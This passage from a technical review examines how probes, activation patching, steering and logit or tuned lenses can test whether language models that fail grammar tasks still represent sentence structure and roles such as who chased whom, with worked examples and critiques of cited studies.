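Control tasks, which Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, test for memorisation more directly. The researcher assigns each word an arbitrary label, such as A for *dog* and B for *cat*, and trains the probe to predict these labels, which it can learn only by memorising words. If the probe does nearly as well on this task as on the real one, researchers can conclude little about the model from the probe's success on the real task.

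Another safeguard is to test the probe on words and constructions missing from its training data. A probe trained on sentences about dogs and cats should also work on sentences about otters and horses. If it learned from active relative clauses that a verb right after *that* means the first animal did the chasing, it will fail on *the dog that was chased by the cat*. Diego-Simón and colleagues cite an earlier study in which structural probes did not carry over to "Jabberwocky" sentences, which have normal grammar but made-up words. Those probes had probably relied partly on familiar words.

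### Testing the probe on the failed items

A probe's overall accuracy can hide a complete failure on the items that matter. Suppose a model scores 50% on a two-option test and a probe scores 75%. The probe could be right on every item that the model gets right and at chance on all the others. In general, if the probe's accuracy is a and the model's is m, the probe's accuracy on the failed items could be as low as:

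(a − m) / (1 − m)

In this example that is 50%, so the overall scores provide no evidence that the structure is decodable where the model fails.

The results of He and colleagues pass this test. They studied base and chat versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When shown both sentences of a minimal pair and asked which was better, the models chose correctly on only 56.1% of the syntax items on average. A linear probe that classified single sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical from the last layer's state at the final token had an F1 score of 97%. If its accuracy was also 97%, the probe was right on at least 93% of the sentences in the pairs that the models got wrong.

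He and colleagues conclude that the models' competence exceeds their performance. Training the models to follow instructions improved their answers to grammar questions while barely changing the probe scores, which fits this view. But the comparison favours the probe, which learned from labelled sentences of the same kinds as the test sentences, while the models answered without examples. A probe trained on BLiMP pairs such as *Only Bill would ever complain* and *Even Bill would ever complain* also just has to detect the word *only*. The inputs differed too, since the probe used hidden states from a sentence on its own and the models answered after reading both sentences inside a question.

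The choice of training items can also make a probe's results misleading. On a two-option test, the model's answer to every failed item is the opposite of the correct one, so a probe trained only on failed items could score 100% on them by detecting the answer the model was about to give and reversing it. A probe trained only on items the model gets right could copy the model's answer, which would make it wrong on every failed item. Researchers should train the probe on both kinds of item and report its accuracy on each. If the model scores exactly 50%, a probe trained on all the items gains nothing by copying or reversing the model's answers.

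### Parse scores and grammar scores

If models rely on the structure that probes recover, we might expect those with higher probe scores to do better on grammar tests. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three parse probes on about 40,000 parsed sentences: the structural probe, a variant of it, and a probe that also predicts the direction of each link. They applied the probes to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP's 67 test sets and compared each model's probe scores with its accuracy on the minimal pairs.

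None of the three probe scores reliably predicted overall grammatical accuracy. The estimated effect was zero for the probe that predicts directions. For the structural probe, the published statistics imply a correlation of about 0.28. With 32 models, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.07 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

Agarwal and colleagues also analysed BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena separately. The only significant correlations were for two of the probes on anaphor agreement (*themselves* versus *itself*). To check whether these correlations reflected sentence structure, they trained a control probe to predict how similar two words are according to GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. The control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms about as well as the structural probe predicted accuracy on anaphor agreement.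 An isolated correlation of this size is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on sentence structure.

Next, they looked at individual items in four difficult test sets. In *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina*, the critical link is between *prints* and *aggravate*, because the verb must agree with *prints*, not *vase*. For each item, they recorded whether the structural probe recovered the critical link and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched (both right or both wrong) on only 40–60% of the items for most models.

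A match rate of 50% can arise in very different ways, as three imaginary cases show:

| | Link found, answer right | Link found, answer wrong | Link missed, answer right | Link missed, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probe finds every link, but the model answers at chance | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| The two outcomes are unrelated | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| The model is always right, but the probe finds only half of the links | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

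The first case is what we would expect if the model finds the link and then fails at a later step. A low match rate is therefore evidence that finding the link is not enough for a right answer, but it is not evidence against a partial procedure. To test for a partial procedure, we need to know how often the probe finds the link when the model answers wrongly.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the parse scores of sentences from pairs that the model got right with those from pairs that it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 test sets had significantly higher scores for the correct pairs in five or more models. They take this as further evidence that parse scores don't predict success. It also suggests that probes can recover about as much structure from the failed items as from the others, which the argument for partial procedures requires. But that would mean something other than the decodable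 structure determines whether the model answers correctly.

### A parse probe can miss what the question needs

These results count against using a general parse score to judge whether a model can handle a particular construction, but they don't show that models work without structure. The score gives the link between *the* and *dog* as much weight as the link between a verb and its subject. To choose *aggravate* over *aggravates*, a model also needs to know that the subject, *prints*, is plural, which a dependency tree doesn't show.

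The two dog-and-cat phrases are an extreme case. In both *the dog that chased the cat* and *the dog that the cat chased*, *chased* has links to *dog*, *cat* and *that*, and the links have the same directions. The trees differ only in which links are labelled "subject" and which "object". The structural probe doesn't predict labels, so it could score 100% on both phrases without revealing anything about who chased whom. Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested the Polar Probe, an extension that predicts labels and directions.

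The probe may also fail on hard sentences. Diego-Simón and colleagues applied both probes to Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large and found that the probes tend to link nearby words. In simple sentences with adverbs between subject and verb, such as *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, a gap of three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 40 percentage points. When a single phrase such as *by the cat* came between the subject and the verb, the Polar Probe produced more wrong parses than right ones. The sentence about the prints and the vase has this structure, so the model may have represented some of the links that Agarwal's probes missed.

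The probes and the models also do worse on different sentences. Language models predict verb forms more confidently when the noun next to the verb has the same number as the subject, because both nouns then take the same verb form. The Polar Probe did worse on those sentences, apparently because it linked the verb to the nearer noun when that noun also agreed with the verb.

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several reasons for the probes' errors. Most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, which may bias the probes towards short links. The models may also encode structure in a form that a linear probe distorts, or they may have failed to work out the structure. A missed link doesn't show which of these caused it.

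### Directions for grammaticality

Two studies from 2026 trained probes to predict whether a sentence is grammatical, rather than to recover its syntax tree. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made ungrammatical copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a linear probe to separate the originals from the copies, then tested it on BLiMP's sentence pairs without further training. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe scored the grammatical sentence higher in 84% of the pairs, compared with 79% for the model's own probabilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 88% and 75%.

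This is stronger evidence than the results of He and colleagues, because the probe was never trained on BLiMP and can't have learned shortcuts specific to its test sets. The probe was also worse than the models' probabilities at separating plausible sentences from implausible ones, so it seems to detect something closer to grammar than to how likely a sentence is.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used a simpler probe. They averaged the hidden states of the grammatical sentences and of the ungrammatical ones and subtracted one average from the other:

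θ = average state of grammatical sentences − average state of ungrammatical sentences

The result is a direction θ in the space of hidden states. After the researchers centre the states so that their average is zero, the probe classifies a new sentence with hidden state h as grammatical if θ · h is positive. Li and Kim tested 25 models, using a direction they calculated from example sentences in linguistics papers and a textbook. The share of the 67 BLiMP sets on which it worked ranged from 13.4% for a model with 14 million parameters to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B.

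Li and Kim counted a probe as working if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points, so some of the successes are modest. They also trained probes on one grammatical phenomenon and tested them on others. Many of these probes worked too, although they were less accurate on average than probes tested on the same phenomenon they were trained on. When Li and Kim trained a probe on unlikely grammatical sentences and likely ungrammatical ones, average accuracy fell by at most about three points in any model. This makes it unlikely that the probe was only measuring how probable a sentence is.

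Another check used probes trained on the states just before the error, where the two sentences of a pair don't yet differ in grammaticality. Those probes detected no signal, but probes trained on the states at the error did. The signal therefore appears when the model reaches the word that makes the sentence ungrammatical, as it should if the model is responding to the error.

Li and Kim's probe did not detect some grammatical contrasts across models. They point out that the models may still represent these contrasts in a form the probe can't detect, though they can't explain why this would affect only some phenomena.

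A grammaticality direction is only indirect evidence of how a model that scores at chance on relative clauses processes them. It may show that the model detects grammatical errors. But *the dog that chased the cat* and *the dog that the cat chased* are both grammatical, so the direction should give the same result for both, whether or not the model represents which animal did the chasing.

### Looking for who did what to whom

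Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, searched for these roles in the hidden states of BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They first compared the states for whole sentences. In all four models, the state for a sentence like *The lawyer saved the author* was more similar to the state for *The author saved the lawyer*, which reverses the roles, than to the state for *The author was saved by the lawyer*, which keeps them. People instead rated sentences with the same roles as more similar.

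A hidden state contains many kinds of information, and the roles might affect only a small part of it. Denning and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to decide from the hidden states whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver. The sentences used 12 constructions, ranging from *The man gave the woman the milk* to *It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man*. The researchers trained each classifier on ten constructions and tested it on the other two, covering all 66 ways of choosing the two. No single cue, such as the word *by*, gives the right answer across all 12 constructions.

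Decoding accuracy was mostly below 60%, with chance at 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged just over 60%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which two constructions the researchers held out. The pattern learned in training evidently applied to some constructions and produced wrong answers on others.

The classifiers did much better when they used attention weights, which determine how much each word's state takes from the others. Denning and colleagues tested all 144 attention heads in BERT, and many carried information about the roles. The best head reached 79% accuracy, and this stayed nearly the same however much the two constructions differed. In most constructions, the verb's attention weight in this head was higher for the giver than for the receiver, wherever each appeared in the sentence.

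The hidden-state test was harder than the attention-head test. For the attention heads, the researchers picked out the verb and nouns and gave the classifier the weights between them. For the hidden states, the classifier had to find the roles in a single state representing the whole sentence. It also had to compare two sentences, and a linear classifier can fail at that even when each state clearly marks the giver, because "same" covers two cases (the man gives in both sentences, or the woman does). The evidence therefore shows that the roles are hard to decode from one summary state, but the hidden states may still contain them.

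The extra weight on the giver also brings more of the giver's information into the verb's hidden state. Denning and colleagues leave the question of whether this affects BERT's output to future work. They could test attention heads only in BERT, because in the other models a word can't draw on later words. The finding may not carry over to the models behind current chatbots.

### When a probe finds nothing

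Wang and colleagues' probe clearly missed information that the models had about ellipsis, in which a speaker leaves out words that the listener can supply. On BLiMP's ellipsis pairs, the probe did worse than the model's own probabilities in all six models they tested. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe was right on 77% of the pairs and the probabilities on 89%. A model calculates its probabilities from its hidden states, so the states must have contained information that the probe did not find. The probe used the final token at one layer, and it had learned its direction from randomly damaged sentences.

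A negative result from a probe can have many causes. The information may be at another word or in another layer, it may take a form that a linear probe can't detect, or it may show up in the attention weights. The probe may also have had too few training sentences, or it may have learned a shortcut that fails on the test items. A small test can also miss a modest success, whether by the probe or in the model's own answers.

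A negative result is more informative if the same probe works where it should. Suppose a probe trained on both kinds of clause, with word cues balanced, identifies the chaser in new subject relatives but scores at chance on new object relatives from the same model. This shows that the method works on that model and that the failure is specific to object relatives. The negative result is stronger evidence if probes at other words and layers also fail, including some with a small nonlinear layer, and if all of them succeed on a larger model that answers correctly.

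Even then, the researcher could conclude only that the smaller model doesn't represent the chaser in object relatives in any of the forms and places tested. If the researcher tested only the hidden state at the end of the phrase, for example, the model might still have matched the animals to their roles in its attention heads.

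## Testing whether internal structure affects the answer

To find out whether a model uses the structure a probe can read from its hidden states, a researcher has to change the states and see whether the answer changes.

### Ways to change a model's internal activity

In ablation, the researcher sets the output of part of the network to zero, or to its average over many inputs. If the answers get worse, the model probably needed that part. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tests whether the model needs one token's state by zeroing it, and whether that state is enough by itself by zeroing all the others. Zero may be an unusual value for the network, though, so a drop in accuracy can reflect general damage.

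Removing a decoded feature is more selective. If a linear probe with weights w can read the chaser from a hidden state h, the researcher can delete the part of h that the probe responds to:

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

In the two-number example from the discussion of probes, h = (2, −1) and w = (1.5, 0.5). Both w · h and ‖w‖² are 2.5, so h′ = h − w = (0.5, −1.5), and the probe's weighted sum falls to zero. If the model's answers stay the same, it wasn't relying on that direction, although it may have another copy of the information elsewhere.

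Steering adds a vector to the state instead of deleting from it, as in h + αw, where α sets how much of w is added to h. A large α can produce states that never occur in normal use, and a changed answer is then weak evidence of how the model usually works. Instead of choosing α by trial and error, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) measures how strongly a concept appears in a prompt where it occurs naturally and uses that amount. It also compares adding the new concept, deleting the old one and doing both.

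Activation patching avoids artificial values altogether, because the replacement comes from the same model's activity on another input.

### A subject–object swap, step by step

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a patching experiment in which a model completes *the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the*. The second input has *actor* in place of *linguist*. For a question about roles, it is better to keep the words and swap them:

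- Clean: *The dog chased the cat. The one that did the chasing was the*
- Corrupted: *The cat chased the dog. The one that did the chasing was the*

Let m be the output readout's score for *dog* minus its score for *cat*. The experiment then has four steps, shown here with invented numbers:

1. Run the model on the clean input and save every hidden state. Here m = 3, so the model answers *dog*.
2. Run it on the corrupted input. Here m = −2, so it answers *cat*.
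3. Run the corrupted input again, but at one word and one layer, overwrite the hidden state with the saved one. Let the rest of the computation continue normally, and record the new m.
4. Calculate the normalised effect, which is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it fully restored the clean preference:

normalised effect = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

If patching the full stop after the first sentence raises m to 1, the effect is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6. The researcher repeats steps 3 and 4 for other words and layers:

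| Patched state | m after the patch | Normalised effect | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First noun, before the first layer | 3.5 | 1.1 | The input has become *The dog chased the dog* |
| Full stop, middle layer | 1 | 0.6 | The state carries some information about the first sentence |
| Final *the*, early layer | −2 | 0 | Information about the animals hasn't arrived yet |
| Final *the*, last layer | 3 | 1 | The state already determines the answer |

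The result in the last row holds for any model, since the readout uses only that state. *A Unifying Perspective* found a similar shift in real models, where patches worked best at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late ones.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) points out that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task. In the swap above, the dog is both the chaser and the first animal in the clean sentence, so a model that always names the first animal would produce the same results. To rule that out, the researcher can use *The dog chased the cat* and *The dog was chased by the cat*, which swap the roles but keep the animals in the same order.

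### What guessing and a partial procedure predict

Suppose a patch replaces the roles in a model's hidden states with the opposite ones and leaves the order of the animals alone. The possible explanations for a chance score then make different predictions:

| What the model does | Can a probe read the roles? | Average change in m |
|---|---|---|
| Never works out the roles | No | None |
| Works out the roles, then answers without using them | Yes | None |
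| Works out the roles, but a bias outweighs them | Yes | Towards the new chaser |
| Names the first animal | Not necessarily | None |

If a model is guessing in the sense that no information about the roles reaches its answer, changing that information leaves m unchanged. If a partial procedure feeds into the answer, m moves in the predicted direction, though the choice may stay the same. In the earlier example, a bias towards "the dog" hides the model's analysis, and m is 2.5 when the dog did the chasing and 1.5 when the cat did. If patching the internal state from the first case into the second raises m from 1.5 to 2.3, the normalised effect is 0.8. The model still answers "the dog" every time, so a researcher who counted only changed answers would miss the effect.

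The second row of the table also describes a partial procedure, even though its m doesn't change. A model may therefore have done some analysis even when the test gives a null result.

The normalised effect is unreliable when a model barely distinguishes the two sentences. If m is 2.01 for the clean run, 1.99 for the corrupted run and 2.05 for the patched run, the effect is 0.06 / 0.02 = 3, a large value produced by tiny fluctuations in m. For a model near chance, it is safer to report the raw change in m, averaged over all pairs, alongside the direction each account predicts.

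Patching can also help locate the failing step. Suppose a model gets *the cat that chased the dog* right and *the dog that the cat chased* wrong, though the cat does the chasing in both. If copying internal states from the easier phrase into the harder one corrects the answer, the later steps probably work and the model is failing to assign the roles correctly. If the answer stays wrong, the patch may have missed the states that matter, or a later step may be failing.

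### When a patch simply supplies the answer

A rescue is weak evidence if the patched state already contained *dog* as the next word to output. This is always a risk when patching at the final word. The risk is smaller when patching at the words of the sentence, provided the question comes afterwards, because the model computed those states before the question appeared.

One control is to patch from an unrelated sentence, such as *The owl heard the frog*. Another is to insert random numbers of the same overall size as the real state. In the worked example, the patch at the full stop raised m from −2 to 1. If a patch from an unrelated sentence raised it to −0.5, half of the rescue would come from erasing the old state, not from the donor's roles. For steering, the matching control is a random direction of the same length.

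A stricter control uses a donor prompt whose intermediate step and final answer would lead the model to different outputs. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) does this with two-step tasks that share their first step, such as finding a word's opposite and then translating it into Spanish or German. Suppose the model has to give the Spanish for the opposite of *hot*, and the patch comes from a prompt asking for the German for the opposite of *big*. The model should answer *pequeño* if the patch carries the intermediate concept *small*, and *klein* if it carries the finished answer. The effects differed depending on whether the intermediate step was visible in the middle layers. On one pair of arithmetic tasks, the patch mainly made the donor's own answer more likely, so it may have carried only that answer.

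The same idea works for roles. Suppose the donor is *The dog chased the cat* with a question about who did the chasing, and the recipient is *The cat chased the dog* with a question about who was chased. The right answer is "the dog" in both cases. If a patch at the final word carries the donor's answer, the recipient's answer stays the same. If it carries the donor's roles, the answer changes to "the cat".

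### Heads that track subjects

Intervening on a model can have little effect even when the model clearly uses grammar. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four of the smallest GPT-2's attention heads, which tend to attend from a verb to its subject. They used 48 sentences such as *The flower by the bed is*, which can continue with *blooming* (true of flowers) or *made* (true of beds). They then forced all four heads to attend only to *bed*.

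Timkey and Linzen's measure has the same form as the normalised effect. It is 1 if the model prefers *blooming* as strongly as it does after *The flower is*, and 0 if it prefers it only as strongly as after *The bed is*. The average was 0.94 without the intervention and 0.72 with it, so the model still mostly treated the flower as the subject. They also compared the four subject heads with random sets of four other heads. On this measure, the random sets had the larger effect in 12% of simulations, too many to conclude that the subject heads have more effect than other heads. On a measure based on all possible next words, the random sets had the larger effect in 3.5% of simulations.

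One explanation is that GPT-2 also carries information about the subject by other routes. If so, a weak effect at one site is poor evidence that a model scoring at chance is guessing, because the same intervention also has a weak effect in a model that gets the subject right.

### Garden paths in a model that fails the questions

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) found stronger effects when they changed several internal features together. They started from fragments such as *After the politician signed the bill*. If a comma comes next, the politician signed the bill, which is the tempting reading, but if *was* comes next, *the bill* is the subject of a new clause.

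To find the features, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. In Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, 65 features had a sizeable influence on the choice between the comma and *was*. Many in the early layers only detected particular words, such as *the*. Some in the later layers responded to subjects, objects or the ends of clauses. Features for both readings were active at the same time, so the model had not settled on one.

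Hanna and Mueller then switched the subject features on and the object features off at *bill*, and moved the end of the clause back to *signed*. This reversed the model's usual preference for the comma. On a second type of sentence, such as *The guitarist knew the song*, the opposite changes made the model favour reading *the song* as the object. Changing the same number of random features had no effect in either case.

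Hanna and Mueller removed all but the selected features and measured how much of the full model's preference those features reproduced, with 1 meaning all of it. The scores were 3.48 for the politician type and 0.20 for the guitarist type, so both sets were missing important features of the mechanism.

Hanna and Mueller also asked yes/no questions about the completed sentences. Pythia-70M scored exactly 50%, often because it gave the same answer to everything. It also scored 50% on easy questions unrelated to garden paths. They therefore continued with Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from Google, which scored 83% on the guitarist type and 71% on the politician type. Changing Gemma's subject and object features barely affected its answers. The features that most influenced its answers simply favoured "yes" or "no", and some of them usually respond to phrases like "Of course".

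The discarded result is more useful here because Pythia-70M is at chance on the questions, yet its subject and object features control which continuations it predicts for the same kind of sentence. Its chance score therefore doesn't show that it lacks the structure. Nobody has tested whether those features also shift the relative probabilities it gives "yes" and "no", which would show whether the structure affects its answers at all.

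### One direction, fifteen languages

A researcher can also train the computer to find the part of a state worth patching. Given a state b from one sentence and a state s from its partner, distributed alignment search looks for a direction a, of length 1, and swaps only the component along it:

new state = b + ((s − b) · a) a

Training adjusts the direction *a* until the swap changes the model's output as intended. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) notes that this method performed best in an earlier comparison of interventions on syntax. But because the method searches for directions that change the answer, success on sentences similar to those used in training proves little by itself.

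In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction learned in one language worked in others. They used four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They studied three constructions: subject–verb agreement (*The man near the cabinet is*, *The men near the cabinet are*), the gender of pronouns, and object gaps (*I know what she saw*). The tests covered 15 languages, though not every language has all three constructions.

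Directions learned in one language changed the predicted grammatical form in other languages, and the effect was larger between languages with similar syntax. The directions had much less effect in two controls. In one, the researchers applied each direction to the other constructions. In the other, they kept the sentence but scored two unrelated continuations, such as *dog* and *run* after *The man beside the car*. A direction that only promoted particular English words would not transfer like this, so the models probably use something more abstract, such as whether the subject is plural. However, identifying a subject as plural is only one step towards working out who did what to whom.

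### Editing a word's role

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, come closer to roles. They ask whether a model's states behave like a list of words paired with positions, such as "cats, subject" and "dogs, object". Adding up vectors for the words alone would give *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats* the same result. They avoid this by combining each word's vector f with a vector r for its role, using the tensor product (a grid containing every number in f multiplied by every number in r):

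state ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + c

Here W and c convert the sum into the model's format. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues fitted this formula to the states of several networks, then replaced the real states with the formula's output. The networks' behaviour changed little, which suggests that the formula preserves most of the information they use.

The formula also allows exact edits. In a sentence like *the clever doctor helped the lawyer*, the researchers can change the role of *clever* from adjective of the subject to adjective of the object. The network then responds as though the lawyer were the clever one. Because the edit changes no words, it tests the use of structure more directly than a patch that brings in a new noun.

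However, the roles in the formula needn't be grammatical. In seven language models, the researchers examined the internal state at the full stop, from which a separate network could often reconstruct the whole preceding sentence. For sentences with varied structures, positions counted from each end of the sentence fitted that state much better than syntactic roles did. The state seems mainly to store word order. A model could store the word order of *the dog that the cat chased* without having identified the cat as the chaser.

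### The trouble with starting from success

Most of this evidence comes from models that do the task well or from items they answer correctly. Boguraev and colleagues trained their directions only on items the models got right, and the models were at least 90% accurate on 115 of 128 templates. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues studied sentence transformations that GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, performed with at least 94% accuracy. *Punctuation and Predicates* kept only questions the model answered correctly. Hanna and Mueller dropped Pythia from the question task because it scored at chance.

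This makes sense if the goal is to explain how models succeed, since patching needs a clean run with the right answer. But it doesn't show whether, on failed items, the mechanism is absent, too weak, or working but later overridden.

For a model at chance, keeping only the pairs it gets right can also create false evidence. If the model's answers depend on quirks unrelated to the roles, it will still get both sentences of a swapped pair right about a quarter of the time. On those pairs, a patch that carries the quirk will move the answer from *cat* to *dog* and look like a transfer of roles. On pairs where both answers were wrong, the same patch will move the answer in the opposite direction, so the effect disappears only when the researcher averages over all the pairs. If a model always answers "the dog", it never gets both sentences right, and the filter removes every pair.

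### A failure that noise can fix

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) intervened on a failing model. They gave Pythia models sentences such as *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*, where the right continuation is *Mary*. An early training snapshot of the 160-million-parameter model scored the right name above the repeated one on only 32% of such items. On average, the right name scored 0.753 lower.

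Dahiya and Blondin replaced the states at the second *John* with states from a sentence that had *Alice* there instead. This raised the average to 0.200, but replacing them with random numbers of the same overall size raised it to 0.167. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from destroying the original states rather than from the donor sentence.

Further experiments traced the harm to a set of attention heads that copied whatever name they read at the first *John*. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with averages taken from sentences without a repeated name, the preference for the right name improved by 0.804. Because the replacements were averages, no particular donor name could explain the improvement. The right name also gained on a third name that wasn't in the sentence, so the improvement didn't come only from a lower score for the repeated name. When the researchers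 changed the name that the heads read at the first *John*, the heads promoted the new name instead.

The early snapshot was following a systematic wrong rule, as its score well below chance already suggested, but it also lacked a working part. In the fully trained model, one head lowers the score of the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin put that head's trained parameters into the early snapshot, the average rose from −0.753 to 0.849. The trained model's average is 3.790, so the change closed 35% of the gap between the two (1.602 / 4.543). This normalised effect was 68% in a model with 410 million parameters and 41% in one with 1 billion.

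### A patching null that couldn't have come out otherwise

In *Encoded but Disconnected* (October 2026), Zhang reported that three models which answer questions about images often have the right answer in their middle layers when they answer wrongly. The questions had the form "Is there a chair in the image?". For 200 errors per model, Zhang applied the output readout to the middle layers. At least one middle layer favoured the right answer in 75% of errors for LLaVA-1.5, 91% for Qwen2.5-VL and 69% for InternVL3.

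Zhang sorted the errors into three categories, using each model's habitual answer ("yes" for LLaVA, "no" for the others):

| Category | Definition | LLaVA | Qwen | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-Override | The wrong answer is the habitual one | 52 | 158 | 84 |
| Encoded-but-Disconnected | The wrong answer isn't habitual, and a middle layer favoured the right one | 148 | 18 | 16 |
| Perception Failure | The wrong answer isn't habitual, and no middle layer favoured the right one | 0 | 24 | 100 |

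To test whether the signal in the middle layers affects the answer, Zhang patched in states from questions the model had answered correctly. Whole-state patches corrected none of 50 errors in LLaVA, none of 44 in Qwen and at most 1 of 50 in InternVL3 at any one place. Zhang concluded that the models encode the right answer in these layers but don't use it.

The design can't support that conclusion. To stop a donor from supplying the answer, Zhang used only donors whose correct answer differed from that of the failed item. On a yes/no test, this means the donor's answer is the one the model has already given. If the right answer is "yes" and the model says "no", the donor is a question to which the model correctly said "no". If the patched state completely controlled the output, the model would say "no" again, and Zhang would count that as no effect.

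The reported number of patches is also uncertain. Zhang reports that 12,600 patches to single attention heads in Qwen corrected no answers, but the stated design of 21 layers, 3 positions, 32 heads and 50 pairs would require 100,800 patches. The appendix also mentions one corrected answer.

There is also some doubt that the middle layers encode the right answer at all. In LLaVA, they favoured the right answer on all 148 errors where that answer was "yes", but on only about one of the 52 where it was "no". Layers that favour "yes" whatever the picture shows would produce this pattern.

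Patching one head in InternVL3 had an effect that stood out from the null, correcting 13 of 50 errors, and 16 of 50 in a second sample. Patching a neighbouring head corrected none, so the location matters. But patching in random numbers corrected 7 of 50, so disturbing the head may be enough to change some answers. The patch can't have worked by passing on the donor's own answer, because that answer was the wrong one in every pair.

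Errors in different categories also responded to different remedies. Urging Qwen and InternVL3 to say "yes" when in doubt corrected about a fifth of their Prior-Override errors and almost none of the others. Adding a middle layer's scores to LLaVA's final ones corrected 122 of 142 Encoded-but-Disconnected errors and no Prior-Override errors. But both remedies push the model towards "yes", and the errors they corrected were wrong "no" answers, so the results don't establish that the categories have different internal causes.

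### Correct values on error trials

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues make a similar argument about text in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (February 2026). Their prompt sets KEY1 to *apple*, continues with filler, sets KEY2 to *banana*, adds more filler and then asks for KEY1. The filler repeats *banana* several times. The researchers distinguish errors where the model outputs something that isn't a possible value from errors where it outputs the wrong one.

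A linear probe was trained on the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B to identify the correct value among about 50 candidates. With 256 filler tokens, the model was right 20% of the time. On trials where the model gave a wrong value, the probe was right 74% of the time, against a chance level of 2%. A probe on a middle layer was right only 8% of the time. In harder versions of the task, the last-layer probe's accuracy fell to between 12% and 39%.

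The 2% baseline is too low, because only two of the candidates are assigned to keys in the prompt. A probe that detected those two words and picked one at random would score 50%. In a second task, where one key takes three values in turn and the model has to give the first, the same strategy would score 33%, and the probe scored 35% at the same length. So the hidden states retain the correct word, but there is less evidence that they link it to the right key. The same problem would arise with *the dog that the cat chased*, where finding *cat* in the hidden state wouldn't show that the model had identified the cat as the chaser.

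Karim and colleagues also patched activity from prompts with random filler into prompts where the competing word caused an error. They used the normalised effect, with m as the correct value's score minus its competitor's. Patching the best attention layers restored 0.18 of the difference in an instruction-tuned version of Qwen, 0.23 in a Llama model and 0.36 in a Gemma model. Patching the late feed-forward parts, which transform each token's state separately, often had negative effects, down to −0.20. A negative effect means that the patched-in activity was worse for the correct value than the activity it replaced, so these results don't establish Karim and colleagues' conclusion that the late feed-forward parts corrupt the answer.

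With 1,024 filler tokens, restating the correct value every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. The model can evidently report a value that appears close to the question, but the restatement supplies the answer. Karim and colleagues also designed controls with irrelevant and false restatements, but published results only for the true ones. They patched whole components, but never the decoded value itself. Replacing that value with another on the error trials, and checking whether the scores shift to match, would test whether it affects the answer.

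## How the answer develops across layers, words and training

An intervention tests whether one internal state affects the answer. A process measure records a model's intermediate states as it reaches an answer, without changing the model. Researchers can take these records across layers, across the words of a sentence, across the steps of the model's written reasoning, or across training by testing copies saved as the model learns. Two models that both score 50% may have different records, because one may favour the right answer until its last few layers while the other never favours it.

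### Reading an answer from every layer

Each layer of a transformer adds something to the hidden state it receives. If hₗ is the state entering layer l, and Fₗ(hₗ) is what the layer adds, the next state is:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

The final state is therefore hₗ plus everything the later layers add. The logit lens skips those additions and applies the output readout directly to hₗ, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary as if the model had stopped at that layer. For example, a researcher can compare the scores for *dog* and *cat* at each layer after the prompt *The dog that the cat chased was brown. The one that did the chasing was the*.

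The logit lens reads earlier layers with a readout made for the final layer, but earlier layers may hold the same information in another form. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but badly on several other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top word was often the word the model had last read, at more than half of the layers.

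The lens also favours some words at every layer, whatever the text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average predictions differed from the model's by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The final predictions of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. On a balanced yes/no test, a lens biased towards "yes" will seem to find the right answer in the middle layers on half the items. This may have happened in Zhang's study of image questions.

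The tuned lens that Belrose and colleagues propose first translates each layer's state into the form the readout expects:

tuned lens(hₗ) = logit lens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

Training chooses the matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ so that the result matches the model's own final prediction on ordinary text. The tuned lens isn't trained on correct answers to a test, so it can't learn the task by itself, as a probe can. It was also much less biased than the logit lens. But because it is trained to predict the final output, it may pick up a feature of the prompt that reliably triggers an error in the last layers, and show that error before the model has made it. For this reason, it is worth running both lenses.

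### What each explanation predicts

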